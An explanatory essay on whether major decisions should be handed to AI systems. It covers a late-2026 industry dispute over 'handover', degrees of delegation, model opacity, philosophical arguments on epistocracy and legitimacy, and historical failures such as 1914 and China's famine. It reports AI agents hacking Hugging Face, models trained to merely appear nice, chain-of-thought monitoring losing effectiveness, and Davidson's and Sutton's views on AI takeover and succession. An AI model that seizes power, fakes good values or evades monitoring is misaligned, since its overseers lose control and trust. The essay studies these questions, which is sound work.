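# Handing Major Decisions to AI Systems: The Arguments, the Evidence and the Risks of Systems People Do Not Understand

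## What it means to hand a decision to an AI system

Handing a decision to an AI system means giving a computer program the right to make a decision that a person or institution would otherwise make. Some people argue that humans have governed themselves badly and that sufficiently capable AI should take over some or most major decisions. Major decisions are those that affect many people or are hard to reverse, such as decisions about war, law, public budgets or the release of a powerful technology. Others answer that this would give power to systems nobody understands, and that self-government matters even when it leads to worse decisions. The transfer of decisions from people to AI systems, whether all at once or gradually, is called handover. In the autumn of 2026, people in Silicon Valley began to speak of "handoverism", which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains as the idea that humanity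 will, or should, give control of its future to AI gently and by choice.

### The dispute of November 2026

Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (11 November 2026) describes a conversation with an unnamed man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He expected humanity to end up ruled by a benevolent AI. This was not the outcome he preferred, but he thought it much better than the one he feared most, in which everyone dies.

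Two weeks later the argument reached the heads of the companies. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that a common view inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is that some decision-making power should be ceded to superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people in nearly every field. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told Mills of a consensus among "some employees" but did not say how many. Mills also cited an old company slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The blogger Zvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, writes that the closest match he could find for the reported view was a slide in a 2023 company deck. He doubts that it went through full corporate approval and notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was not the one speaking. Such a slide shows how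 somebody at the company was thinking at the time but is weak evidence of company policy. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. An Axios spokesperson told *Newsweek* that the site stands by the report, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

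According to Mills, Amodei told *The New York Times* in February 2026 that people will really want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions, though society will need time to adapt. In a CBS interview the same month, Mills reports, he argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. In November 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay from the same year, described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people. The remark about research is a forecast and the economy is speculation, but the remark about life-critical decisions is a recommendation. Mills also reports him saying that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where people make worse decisions.

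Amodei answered on X the same day. He called the charge absurd, wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea", and likened the case for rule by AI to the ancient case for autocracy. He distinguished governance from automation, by which he meant AI driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from end to end. He said his view of automation was mixed because it will save many lives, but some uses may need limits, above all the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He cited several of his essays in support of democratic control but did not address his earlier remarks about turning decisions over, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* pointed out.

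His rivals had spoken first, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Wang added that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path", but he did not say whether Meta was on that path. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said earlier that month that a cure for cancer in exchange for all human agency would be "a terrible sales pitch", and he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". He had made a similar argument in October, in an interview covered in The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, saying that the world should accept some harm from AI so that people keep their agency, but not a serious loss of control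 to AI. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a company essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

All three executives publicly reject a handover of society. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, repeating slogans about human agency while building the same kind of product as everyone else. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. All three men sell automation, and Anthropic had listed its shares only a week before. Their statements are good evidence of what they think the public wants to hear, but weaker evidence of what their companies will do.

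### Four levels of delegation

People disagree about handing decisions to AI partly because the word "decision-making" covers arrangements that have little in common. Delegation means giving another person or system the task of making a decision, whether or not the delegator can take it back. The important difference is how much decision authority, or right to settle the matter, comes with the task.

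Taking advice from an AI system does not hand it any part of the decision. *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes using AI to gather citizens' opinions, find common ground among them and suggest compromises. A town council that reads an AI summary of residents' opinions before voting on a bus route has taken advice, since the councillors can ignore the summary and voters can hold them to account for the result.

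A system can also carry out a task from start to finish. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had designed more efficient quantum computing circuits for eight computational tasks. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the model proposed a design, an automated evaluator scored it, and the model used the score to improve its next attempt, with no human input between rounds. Some of the results improved on published circuits by a factor of ten or more. Someone must still choose to use a finished design before it has any effect.

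When an AI system has authority over one kind of case, people no longer have that last choice. If a child runs into the road, the software of a driverless car brakes or swerves without anyone approving it first, and the passenger finds out afterwards. Amodei classes driving as automation, along with drug design and software, but the cases are only partly alike, because a drug candidate must pass trials and a regulator before a patient takes it, while a moving car's decisions go through no such check. Mills reports that people who favour giving AI more authority use the same example for the opposite purpose. They argue that once statistics show driverless cars are safer, it is logical for humans to drive far less, and refusing to hand over control in other fields becomes irrational too. Amodei's remark about life-critical cases belongs at this level of authority. So does an autonomous weapon,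 which would have authority to kill within whatever limits its commanders set.

Authority over society is the right to decide the rules and allocations everyone lives under. An AI system would have this authority if it divided income across a whole country and no parliament could overrule it. Parekh names five current visions of AI authority, including "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman". Amodei's denial concerns this level of authority, and his life-critical remark does not contradict that denial. His passage on an AI-run economy comes closer to contradicting it, although he offered it as one possibility and added that the distribution could derive from human values.

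A society can give machines authority over everything without ever voting to do so, by handing over one kind of decision at a time. Once machines settle loans, medical treatment, policing and military targeting, little may remain for a parliament to decide. Amodei's critics have this gradual transfer in mind, and Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* that market competition could push companies into it. The distinction between governance and automation therefore holds for any single decision, but it is less reassuring when many decisions are handed over.

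How much each transfer matters depends on whether people can undo the decision. A decision is reversible if people can later restore the earlier situation, at least roughly, without unacceptable expense or harm. The council can bring back the old bus route next month. Nobody can undo a missile strike, or recall the files of a powerful AI model once thousands of strangers have copied them. Many decisions are only partly reversible. A legislature can repeal a bad tax, but the firms that closed because of it stay closed.

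Authority handed to an AI system can be hard to recover. Altman's first fear, in an interview reported in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, is that people will give up control to far more capable systems, on purpose or by accident, and be unable to regain it. To prevent this, people need both a legal right to take authority back and an override, which is the practical ability to reject or reverse a system's decision in time. One common safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must approve each decision before it takes effect. It works only if that person has the time and knowledge to refuse.

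### Models, training, agents and opacity

Claude, ChatGPT and similar systems are built around a trained model, which consists of a file of billions of numbers and a procedure that does arithmetic on them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers start with random numbers and run a training program that adjusts them, rather than choosing the values themselves. The program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have made the actual word more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model attempts questions and problems, people or automatic graders score the attempts, and the program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely.

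Perplexity is a standard measure of the prediction stage. A perplexity of ten means that a model's next-word predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's IQ and wants the industry to use it, along with other tests, to set limits on capability.

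In ordinary software, such as a tax calculator, a programmer writes the rule for each income band, and anyone who doubts a result can find the line of code responsible for it. A trained model has no such line. Its makers choose the training text, the grading and the size of the model, and the training process produces its behaviour. When Anthropic's spokesperson says that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, they are describing the aim of the training. People must test Claude to find out whether it behaves that way in an unfamiliar situation.

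An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can take a series of actions toward a goal without a person choosing each step. The model receives the goal and produces a command, such as a web search or a change to a file. Another program runs the command and returns the result, and the model then produces the next command, until the job ends or somebody stops it. Unlike a model that only answers questions, which can mislead its reader, an agent can act before anybody reads its output. In the summer of 2026, agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

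A system is opaque when people can observe its outputs but nobody, including its makers, can reliably establish the reasons for them. Opacity is different from secrecy. Anthropic's engineers can read all of the billions of numbers in Claude and still not know why it gave one answer and not another, so the company employs a research team to study how Claude reaches its decisions. Developers also read the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem before it answers. Brockman warned in November that this method may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it out, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

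### What the systems can do in late 2026

A few years ago most of this was hypothetical. In mid-November, Zvi's *AI #195* listed the newest models as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpoge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. The proof has passed several important computer checks, and independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid, according to reporting cited in The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. Zvi writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. AI systems' abilities remain uneven,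 and in the same issue Zvi calls them remarkably bad at writing.

AI systems also do much of the work of building AI. Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, and that each new Claude model speeds up development of the next. This is the company's own count, and writing most of the code does not mean making most of the decisions. But the trend leads towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with decreasing human involvement. Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to do this without meaningful human supervision. On 30 November the company postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also adopted an experimental rule that limits what it delegates to its own systems. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier,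 it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

### What the evidence has to answer

The case for handing decisions to AI systems is partly about legitimacy, the moral right to make decisions that bind others, so measurement alone cannot settle it. But evidence can help show whether people decide badly, whether machines would decide better in ways that people can verify, and who would hold the power.

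Human failures alone do not justify handing a decision to an AI system, since the system might have failed too. Driverless cars are fairly simple to compare with human drivers, using crashes per mile on similar roads. But a war or a national budget happens once, and nobody can see how the other choice would have turned out. Decisions and answers also vary as much in how easily they can be checked. A computer can check the Riemann proof line by line, so mathematicians need not trust Claude or understand how it found the argument. No program can check in this way whether a country should have gone to war.

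In a 2025 interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI. He has since suggested joint oversight by a group of democratic governments, because he fears that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a legitimate process would have begun by asking the public whether to build such systems at all, whereas the companies ask only how people would like them adjusted. In the proposals of 30 November, OpenAI would have the laboratories agree on limits among themselves, while Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders could block a model, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar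 cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Both proposals assume that somebody can still direct the system. Giving authority to an AI system gives it to the system's makers if the system does what they intend, but otherwise gives it to something that nobody chose.

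## The philosophical case for and against letting the better decider decide

The argument for handing major decisions to AI systems has four premises:

1. Human decisions have caused great harm that people could have avoided.
2. An AI system would cause less harm if it made those decisions instead.
3. People can know this before they hand the decisions over.
4. People lose nothing of comparable worth by handing them over.

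If all four premises are true, people should hand the decisions over. Historians can examine the harm that human decisions have done, and experimenters can compare people with machines, at least on decisions that come up often. People also need good grounds for believing beforehand that a system is the better decider. Without them, a country that gave the system its national budget would be choosing well only by luck, even if the system did decide better. The premise about what people lose is moral, and no experiment can settle how much it matters that people govern themselves.

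Comparing harms also requires moral judgement. A government that closes a coal mine puts miners out of work but cleans the air for the towns downwind. Nobody can say whether an AI system would do less harm here until somebody has decided how much each effect counts.

### Rule by those who know

Plato made the most famous ancient version of the argument in the *Republic*, where he compares a democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has studied navigation. He wanted philosophers to rule instead, after training until the age of fifty. They would own no private property, so they would have little to gain from ruling. Political philosophers now call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy".

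In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), the philosopher David Estlund uses the example of an exam to reconstruct Aristotle's argument against rule by the wisest citizen alone. The best student in a class would score higher in a team with the next few best students than alone, even though adding them lowers the team's average ability. In the same way, the wisest citizen would govern better with others. But Aristotle thought that if one person were so much wiser than the rest that consulting them would gain nothing, that person ought to rule. No such person has appeared, but people who expect superintelligence describe it in roughly these terms. Estlund adds that even where discussion with many people improves a decision, the wise could listen to everyone and then be the only ones to vote. An AI system that surveyed millions of citizens before deciding for them would be doing the same thing.

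John Stuart Mill proposed a milder arrangement in the nineteenth century, with at least one vote for everyone and extra votes for the educated. The best-known epistocrat today is Jason Brennan, whose draft chapter of *Against Democracy* appears in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Return of the Philosopher King?* He thinks philosopher kings would govern better than voters do but agrees with Aristotle that none are available. He argues that governing is too difficult for one person and that an office with that much power would attract people who would abuse it. He considers other forms of epistocracy, such as weighting each vote by the voter's score on a political knowledge quiz, or letting a body of knowledgeable people veto laws that a parliament has passed. Brennan thinks the choice between these systems and democracy depends only on which performs better. Since nobody has tried the most promising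 forms of epistocracy, he claims only that there are good grounds to presume some form would outperform democracy.

Brennan worries that a philosopher king's work would be too difficult for one person and that the office would attract people who would abuse it. An AI system might manage the work, since it can run as thousands of copies, but the same people would then compete to control the system. The veto is the easiest of his proposals to adapt, because a parliament could go on passing laws while an AI system struck down the bad ones. This would be a larger power than it sounds, since a system that could block every budget until it got one it accepted would have a large influence on what the budget contained.

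### Davidson and Sutton on AI taking power

Tom Davidson works at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), he asks whether it would be worse for a person to use AI to seize the world or for an AI system to seize it. He first compares the average person with the average AI system, and expects the AI system to behave better. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, he argues, while developers reward models for being helpful and honest and can monitor them far more closely than anyone monitors a child.

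However, only some people and some AI systems would seize power, so the relevant comparison is between those that would, not between the overall averages. As an invented example, suppose that people's values average 0 on a moral scale where higher is better, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Suppose that AI systems' values average 1, but with a standard deviation of 3, because nobody knows much about what values future systems will have. If both groups follow a bell curve and every person and system below −2 seizes power, the AI systems that do so have worse values (about −3.6 on average) than the people who do (about −2.4), even though AI systems as a whole have better values on average.

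Davidson then argues that this cut-off is not quite the right model, because whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and cooperation than on how good their long-term aims are. Training might therefore fail to give a system that restraint but still give it decent aims. He adds that people who seize power may be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in AI, and that a very capable system would make fewer catastrophic blunders. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He calls the piece a rough research note and gives a strong reason to doubt his conclusion: future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming, which reward success rather than kindness. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question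 earlier and reached the opposite conclusion.

Neither of Davidson's outcomes is a handover by consent, and a system could be better than a dictator but much worse than an elected government. His comparison does count against the assumption that a human in charge is always safer. A handover by consent would avoid the selection effect in his argument, because people would not be choosing among systems that had already seized power. But it would introduce another, because Davidson notes that training rewards models for *appearing* nice, and people would presumably give power to the systems that appeared nicest.

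The computer scientist Richard Sutton goes further. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards. In a 2023 talk on "AI succession" and in later interviews, he has argued that nobody governs the world as a whole, that researchers will discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that AI will inevitably succeed humanity, and urges people to prepare for this and to consider regarding the machines as their offspring.

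Succession could be inevitable and still be bad, so the forecast alone gives nobody a reason to welcome it. The last step of the forecast is also doubtful, since the most intelligent people alive today do not generally run countries. The case for welcoming succession therefore depends on the comparison with offspring, which is meant to answer the premise about loss. Parents do not think they have lost something when their grown children stop obeying them. But parents have known their children for decades and have a fair idea of what they care about. Sutton's position would be stronger if people had similar grounds for thinking that the machines would continue what humans value. Succession also means giving up any right to take power back, which delegation need not involve.

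### Being right and being in charge

Estlund agrees with the epistocrat that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others, but he denies that knowing better gives them the right to rule. In Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), his contribution to an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan about giving economists more political power, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, people could find out whether Catholics have a right to rule by deciding whether Catholicism is true, and if the Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide.

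Expertise alone does not give someone the authority to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund argues that a claim to rule must also be acceptable to people with a wide range of views, excluding only the crazy and the vicious. Many of these people will be mistaken and may reject an expert's claim even when the expert is correct, in which case the expert has no right to rule. Consent could also give an expert authority, as when a patient agrees to treatment, but Estlund points out that most people have never consented to the government that rules them. Similarly, a passenger in a driverless taxi has agreed to the software's decisions, but a pedestrian on the same street has not.

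*Why Not Epistocracy?* tests this condition on Mill's extra votes. Estlund assumes that education helps people rule wisely, but educated people might also have a trait that cancels the benefit, such as being more racist than everyone else. A government could correct for known differences by choosing a sample of educated voters with the right mix of race, class and gender, but it could not correct for traits that nobody has thought of or can measure. Estlund imagines, for example, that the educated turn out to be more sexually frustrated and govern as irrational puritans. Given how privileged groups have ruled in the past, a citizen who suspects a hidden flaw is neither crazy nor vicious. Estlund thinks this reasonable suspicion is enough to defeat the scheme, even if it is wrong.

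He was writing about people, but the argument applies at least as well to trained models, because a model can have tendencies that its makers never intended and cannot find by inspecting it. People also have centuries of experience with educated rulers and only a few years with language models. A citizen who suspects a hidden flaw in a model with superb test results therefore has better grounds than one who suspects the same of the graduates. The suspicion becomes harder to defend as a long public record builds up. That could happen with emergency braking, but it is hard to see how it could happen with decisions about going to war.

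Several critics think Estlund's condition proves too much. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund conceded there, in *On Bosses* (2006), that majorities boss people too and that some bosses can be legitimate. Thomas Mulligan argues that objections of Estlund's kind would rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement as well as epistocracy. *Estlund on Epistocracy* contends that these objections fail to block every form of epistocracy. Estlund accepts part of the criticism, since his own argument prevents him from defending equal votes on the ground that they produce wiser decisions. Any defence of equal votes must appeal to fairness or equal respect instead.

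Brennan's reply is more useful to people who favour a handover. He agrees that knowledge gives nobody a right to rule. For example, his sister-in-law, a dietitian, may not force him to follow a diet. But he argues that incompetence is a good reason to keep power away from someone, because other people bear the consequences. If voters are incompetent compared with a machine, Brennan's principle may justify taking power from them, but it does not justify giving that power to the machine. He says himself that the principle leaves open what, if anything, justifies political power.

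Estlund's objection therefore does not rule out all AI authority. A parliament that voted to let software keep aircraft apart would not commit the fallacy he describes, because the software's authority would come from the vote and not from its skill.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher adapts Estlund's worry to software. He defines algocracy as a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in public decisions. A tax office that audits whoever its software selects is already partly algocratic. Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure must let people participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both.

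Danaher's argument rests on his view that results and procedures both matter. On this view, a court may not torture witnesses even when this would make its verdicts more accurate, and a government that treats everyone with respect can still be faulted for leading them into disaster. Accuracy therefore counts in a system's favour, but it cannot make up for every other failing.

Danaher thinks taxpayers must be able to examine and challenge the factors the software uses to find likely tax evaders, though they need not follow every calculation. Knowing the software's purpose is not enough. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so that unrelated products sit side by side. Everyone understands that this is meant to save room and time, but no worker can find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public decisions will go the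 same way, as systems that are easy to follow at first grow more complex until people depend on them without understanding them.

One remedy is to have people review the system's decisions, which Danaher expects to fail where nobody can interpret the system. Where only experts can, review gives them power, and Estlund's problem returns. Another remedy is to give every citizen a personal AI assistant to explain the official systems, but citizens would then depend on whoever built the assistant, and they might simply learn to defer to it. Danaher takes his evidence from chess, where teams of humans and computers played the best games at the time. Top-ranked players could be at a disadvantage in those games because they second-guessed the computer too often.

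Danaher still sees benefits in governments using algorithms, which can find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss. He also takes seriously Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' prejudices, although programmers can build their own prejudices into the code. He concludes that there is a trade-off between better results and understanding, and he is pessimistic about finding a way to have both.

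*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity is not wrong in itself and undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of obligations owed to them. A woman who loses a benefit and cannot find out why cannot appeal properly. If she received an accurate explanation and a fair hearing, it might not matter that nobody understood the rest of the system. Human government is opaque too. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, and nobody can inspect a minister's brain. Danaher answers that deference to experts is a compromise people should escape if they can. A better answer is that voters who understand nothing about interest rates can still remove the government that appointed the bank's governor. The comparison with human government therefore weakens his demand for understanding much more than his demand for participation.

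### Could an AI system pass Raz's test?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority is more favourable to delegation. According to his "service conception", authority exists to serve the people who obey it. Someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their instructions than by working out what to do yourself. A patient already has reason to take a dose that will cure her without poisoning her. If the pharmacist's instructions bring her closer to that dose than her own judgement would, she should follow them. She should also let them replace her own calculation, because treating them as one more opinion to weigh would bring back the errors she went to the pharmacist to avoid.

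Raz added the condition that even an excellent adviser has no authority on matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. Choosing a husband or wife is an obvious example.

This test does not require the authority to be human, and some AI systems may already pass it in a narrow field. A passenger in a driverless car has reason to avoid hitting a child, so if the software brakes sooner and more reliably than she would, she does better to leave the braking to it. The test is harder to pass for a system that would govern. Its instructions must help its subjects do what they have reason to do, and a system with different aims could give good instructions for years and then stop. Its subjects also need some way of knowing that it serves them. They need no authority when they can check an answer directly, as mathematicians can with the Riemann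 proof. Otherwise they must rely on the system's record in similar cases, which does not exist for unprecedented decisions.

*Authority and Expertise* raises a related difficulty for epistocracy. An expert's instructions are worth following only if people can identify what the instructions require more easily than they can judge the reasons themselves. In a society with many different outlooks, citizens may have no reason to make a policy of obeying experts, or may have reason to obey different ones, so no expert has authority over everybody. Raz accepted that authority could be uneven, so that a government might have it over most people on the safety of a drug but not over a leading pharmacologist. People would have to establish that an AI system was better than everyone at everything before concluding that even the pharmacologist should obey it, and they would disagree about whether it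 was.

Raz's test therefore supports handing over one kind of decision at a time, and only to systems with a record that people can examine. It offers little support for giving a single system authority over society. His condition about deciding for oneself may rule that out entirely, depending on whether self-government is more like choosing a spouse, where making the choice oneself matters most, or choosing a dose of medicine, where getting it right matters most.

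### What self-determination is worth

If a system's decisions were always right and everyone knew it, the premises about harm and knowledge would be true, and only the premise about loss would be open to dispute.

Some reasons to value self-government depend on its effects. Mill thought that having a vote improves people, and people who never make decisions may lose the ability to notice a bad one or take back control. These are good reasons to be careful with a fallible system, but they are much weaker against an infallible one. Other reasons do not depend on effects. A moral agent acts and has to answer for it, while a moral patient is someone whom others treat well or badly. Danaher worries that people who follow the advice of AI assistants will become moral patients, receiving the machines' wisdom without shaping their own lives.

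Some theologians argue that a good and all-powerful God allows evil because a world with free choice is better than a harmless world without it. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to reject rule by an infallible machine. But choices often harm people who did not make them. A child who dies in a war that adults voted for gains nothing from the adults' freedom to choose. People also give up some of this freedom without regret. For example, the law forbids burglary victims from punishing the burglar themselves, and most people regard this as an achievement of civilisation.

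Each voter would lose very little direct influence in a handover, because a single vote hardly ever changes the result of a national election. The larger loss would be collective, because a population can now change its mind about how it wants to live and then act on the change. If an infallible system responded to every such change, it would be hard to say exactly what people had lost, apart from the knowledge that they had done it themselves. People disagree about whether this knowledge is worth a great many avoidable deaths or almost none, and no argument in this debate seems likely to bring them together.

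### Does the case against autocracy apply "word for word"?

In a post of 25 November, which NDTV Profit printed in full, Amodei doubts that autocracies make better or faster decisions than democracies. He argues that even if they did, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He claims that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

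The part of the argument about legitimacy does apply to AI systems. On this view, a dictator's rule is illegitimate, however good his decisions are, because his subjects have no say and cannot remove him. Good decisions would not make an AI system's rule legitimate either if people had no say over it and could not remove it.

The traditional case against autocracy also includes practical objections, and these change when the ruler is a machine. Dictators enrich their families and take revenge on their enemies. An AI system might have no motive to do either, which would weaken the case against it. But people understand what dictators want and can bargain with them or predict what they will do, whereas nobody can yet reliably establish what an AI system is pursuing. A dictator also needs soldiers and tax collectors, who sometimes refuse to obey him, and eventually he dies. A system that could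 do the work of soldiers and tax collectors would not need their loyalty, and software does not grow old. If such a system governed badly, people would have fewer ways to get rid of it than they have with a human tyrant.

People who favour a limited handover can also point out that a parliament could give an AI system authority by law and later repeal the law, whereas dictators usually take power or refuse to give it back. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for no more than six months at a time. Modern democracies let central banks set interest rates and let judges overturn statutes, partly because they expect this to produce better decisions. Taken literally, Amodei's "never" would rule out these arrangements. His argument is much stronger against a transfer that people cannot reverse, even one that begins with a vote. A vote to end voting also binds people who had no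 part in it, including those not yet born.

### Decisions with no correct answer

All of these arguments depend on there being a better decision to find. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, argues that often there is none. He first rejects two simpler rules about what to delegate. One is to keep high-stakes decisions for people, but people already let software drive cars and approve loans. The other is to keep personal decisions for people, but if one job really were best for you, it would be absurd to ignore that fact because the decision is personal.

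Kozlovski focuses on whether the values in a decision can be measured on a single scale. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, he describes someone choosing between work as a musician, which would be more satisfying, and work as an accountant, which would be more secure. Suppose that neither job is better overall. If they were equally good, raising the accountant's salary by $500 a year would make accounting the better choice, but usually it does not. The jobs are therefore neither equal nor ranked, and Chang calls such options "on a par". Someone who faces them has no correct answer to discover and has to commit to being one kind of person or another. An algorithm could choose for her, but she would lose the chance to make that commitment. Kozlovski thinks societies face the same kind of choice when they decide whether scarce health care should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit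 most.

If he is right, no system can be more accurate than people about these choices, so the premise that AI would do less harm does not apply to them. But philosophers disagree about what the $500 example shows. Some think one job is better and the person cannot tell which. If so, a better-informed adviser could help. Others think the word "better" is too vague to settle the case. Kozlovski's argument also covers only part of what governments do. A choice between two flood barriers that cost the same may have a correct answer even if the choice between flood barriers and schools has none.

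In *What machines shouldn't do*, Scott Robbins (2025) argues that machines should not make evaluations at all. On his view, a scanner may report that a bag contains a knife, but no machine should report that the bag's owner is suspicious. Inspectors can open the bag and count the scanner's mistakes, but they have no independent fact against which to check a judgement of suspicion. Robbins adds that machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires and that they should not be in a position to change people's values. He also argues that people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI cannot supply. In an earlier interview with Delta, soon after the Dutch government fell over false accusations of child benefit fraud, he similarly said that nobody should delegate a decision that requires an explanation, such as accusing someone of fraud.

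Current models readily produce considerations when asked, so Robbins's last reason now depends on whether those considerations actually produced the judgement. A judge's written reasons may also differ from what moved her, but the public can see her mistakes and a higher court can reverse her. Robbins's point about measurement is harder to answer. Researchers can measure how often a machine agrees with experienced officers about who looks suspicious, but if the officers share a prejudice, perfect agreement would show only that the machine shares it.

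The most natural reply to both Kozlovski and Robbins is that people already delegate choices of this kind to officials. A health minister who divides money between hospices and the care of premature babies makes a commitment on behalf of millions of people, and few of them think she has taken away their agency. But she has to defend the choice in public, and voters who want a different commitment can elect someone else. A parliament could try to keep this accountability by setting the priorities itself and having an AI system only apply them. But if it told the system to put the worst off first, the system would still have to decide whether a blind man is worse off than a woman in constant pain.

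## What history shows about human decisions

Human decisions have caused tens of millions of avoidable deaths, so history supports the first premise of the argument for delegation. The argument also depends on what went wrong in each case, and historians disagree much more about that. A more capable decision-maker would help leaders who misread their situation, but it would do little for people whose leaders understood the situation and had other goals.

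### Leaders who had warnings

On 28 July 1914 the German Kaiser read Serbia's reply to an Austrian ultimatum and wrote that it removed every reason for war. His ally Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same day. At about the same time Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, warned the chancellor that a general war would ruin European civilisation for decades, but kept pressing for mobilisation. On 1 August the Kaiser asked Moltke to send the army only against Russia. Moltke refused because the army's one current plan began with an attack in the west. The war killed 9 to 11 million soldiers. Estimates of civilian deaths range from about 6 million to 13 million, depending mainly on how many deaths from hunger, disease and massacre historians attribute to the war.

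Historians still dispute whether the First World War began through a blunder. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark describes leaders in several capitals who took risks without grasping what would follow. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders accepted a European war because they hoped to dominate the continent. A better adviser might have stopped the leaders Clark describes, but the leaders Fischer describes would have used its advice to try to win the war.

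China's famine of 1959–61 was the deadliest on record. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths in the countryside. The historian Frank Dikötter estimates 45 million, about 10 million more than most experts do, as James C. Scott notes in the *London Review of Books* (*Tombstone*).

In an earlier version of their paper, Meng and colleagues calculate that China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive, so a shortage of food does not explain these deaths. The regions that grew the most food per person had the highest death rates, the reverse of the usual pattern. The economists blame the way the state collected grain. The state based each region's quota on the harvest it expected, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust the quota once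 the real harvest came in.

This could starve the better farmers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one region expects 300 kilograms of grain per person and another expects 220, and the state plans to take 100 from the first and 20 from the second, leaving each with 200. If both harvests fall by a fifth and the state still takes the same amounts, the first region keeps 140 of its 240 kilograms and the second keeps 156 of its 176. If a person needs 145 kilograms to survive, people in the more productive region starve, although the two regions together have enough.

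In July 1959 Mao Zedong's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him criticising the failures of the Great Leap Forward, the campaign to collectivise farming and industrialise China quickly. Party leaders had met that month intending to moderate the campaign, but Mao dismissed Peng and intensified it. Local officials had inflated harvest figures to please their superiors, and an AI planner would have received the same figures. To correct the quotas in time, it would have needed accurate figures and the power to overrule Mao. Officials also applied the quotas as a fixed rule, regardless of what they saw in the fields, so the resulting famine is evidence against rigid procedures at least as much as against human discretion.

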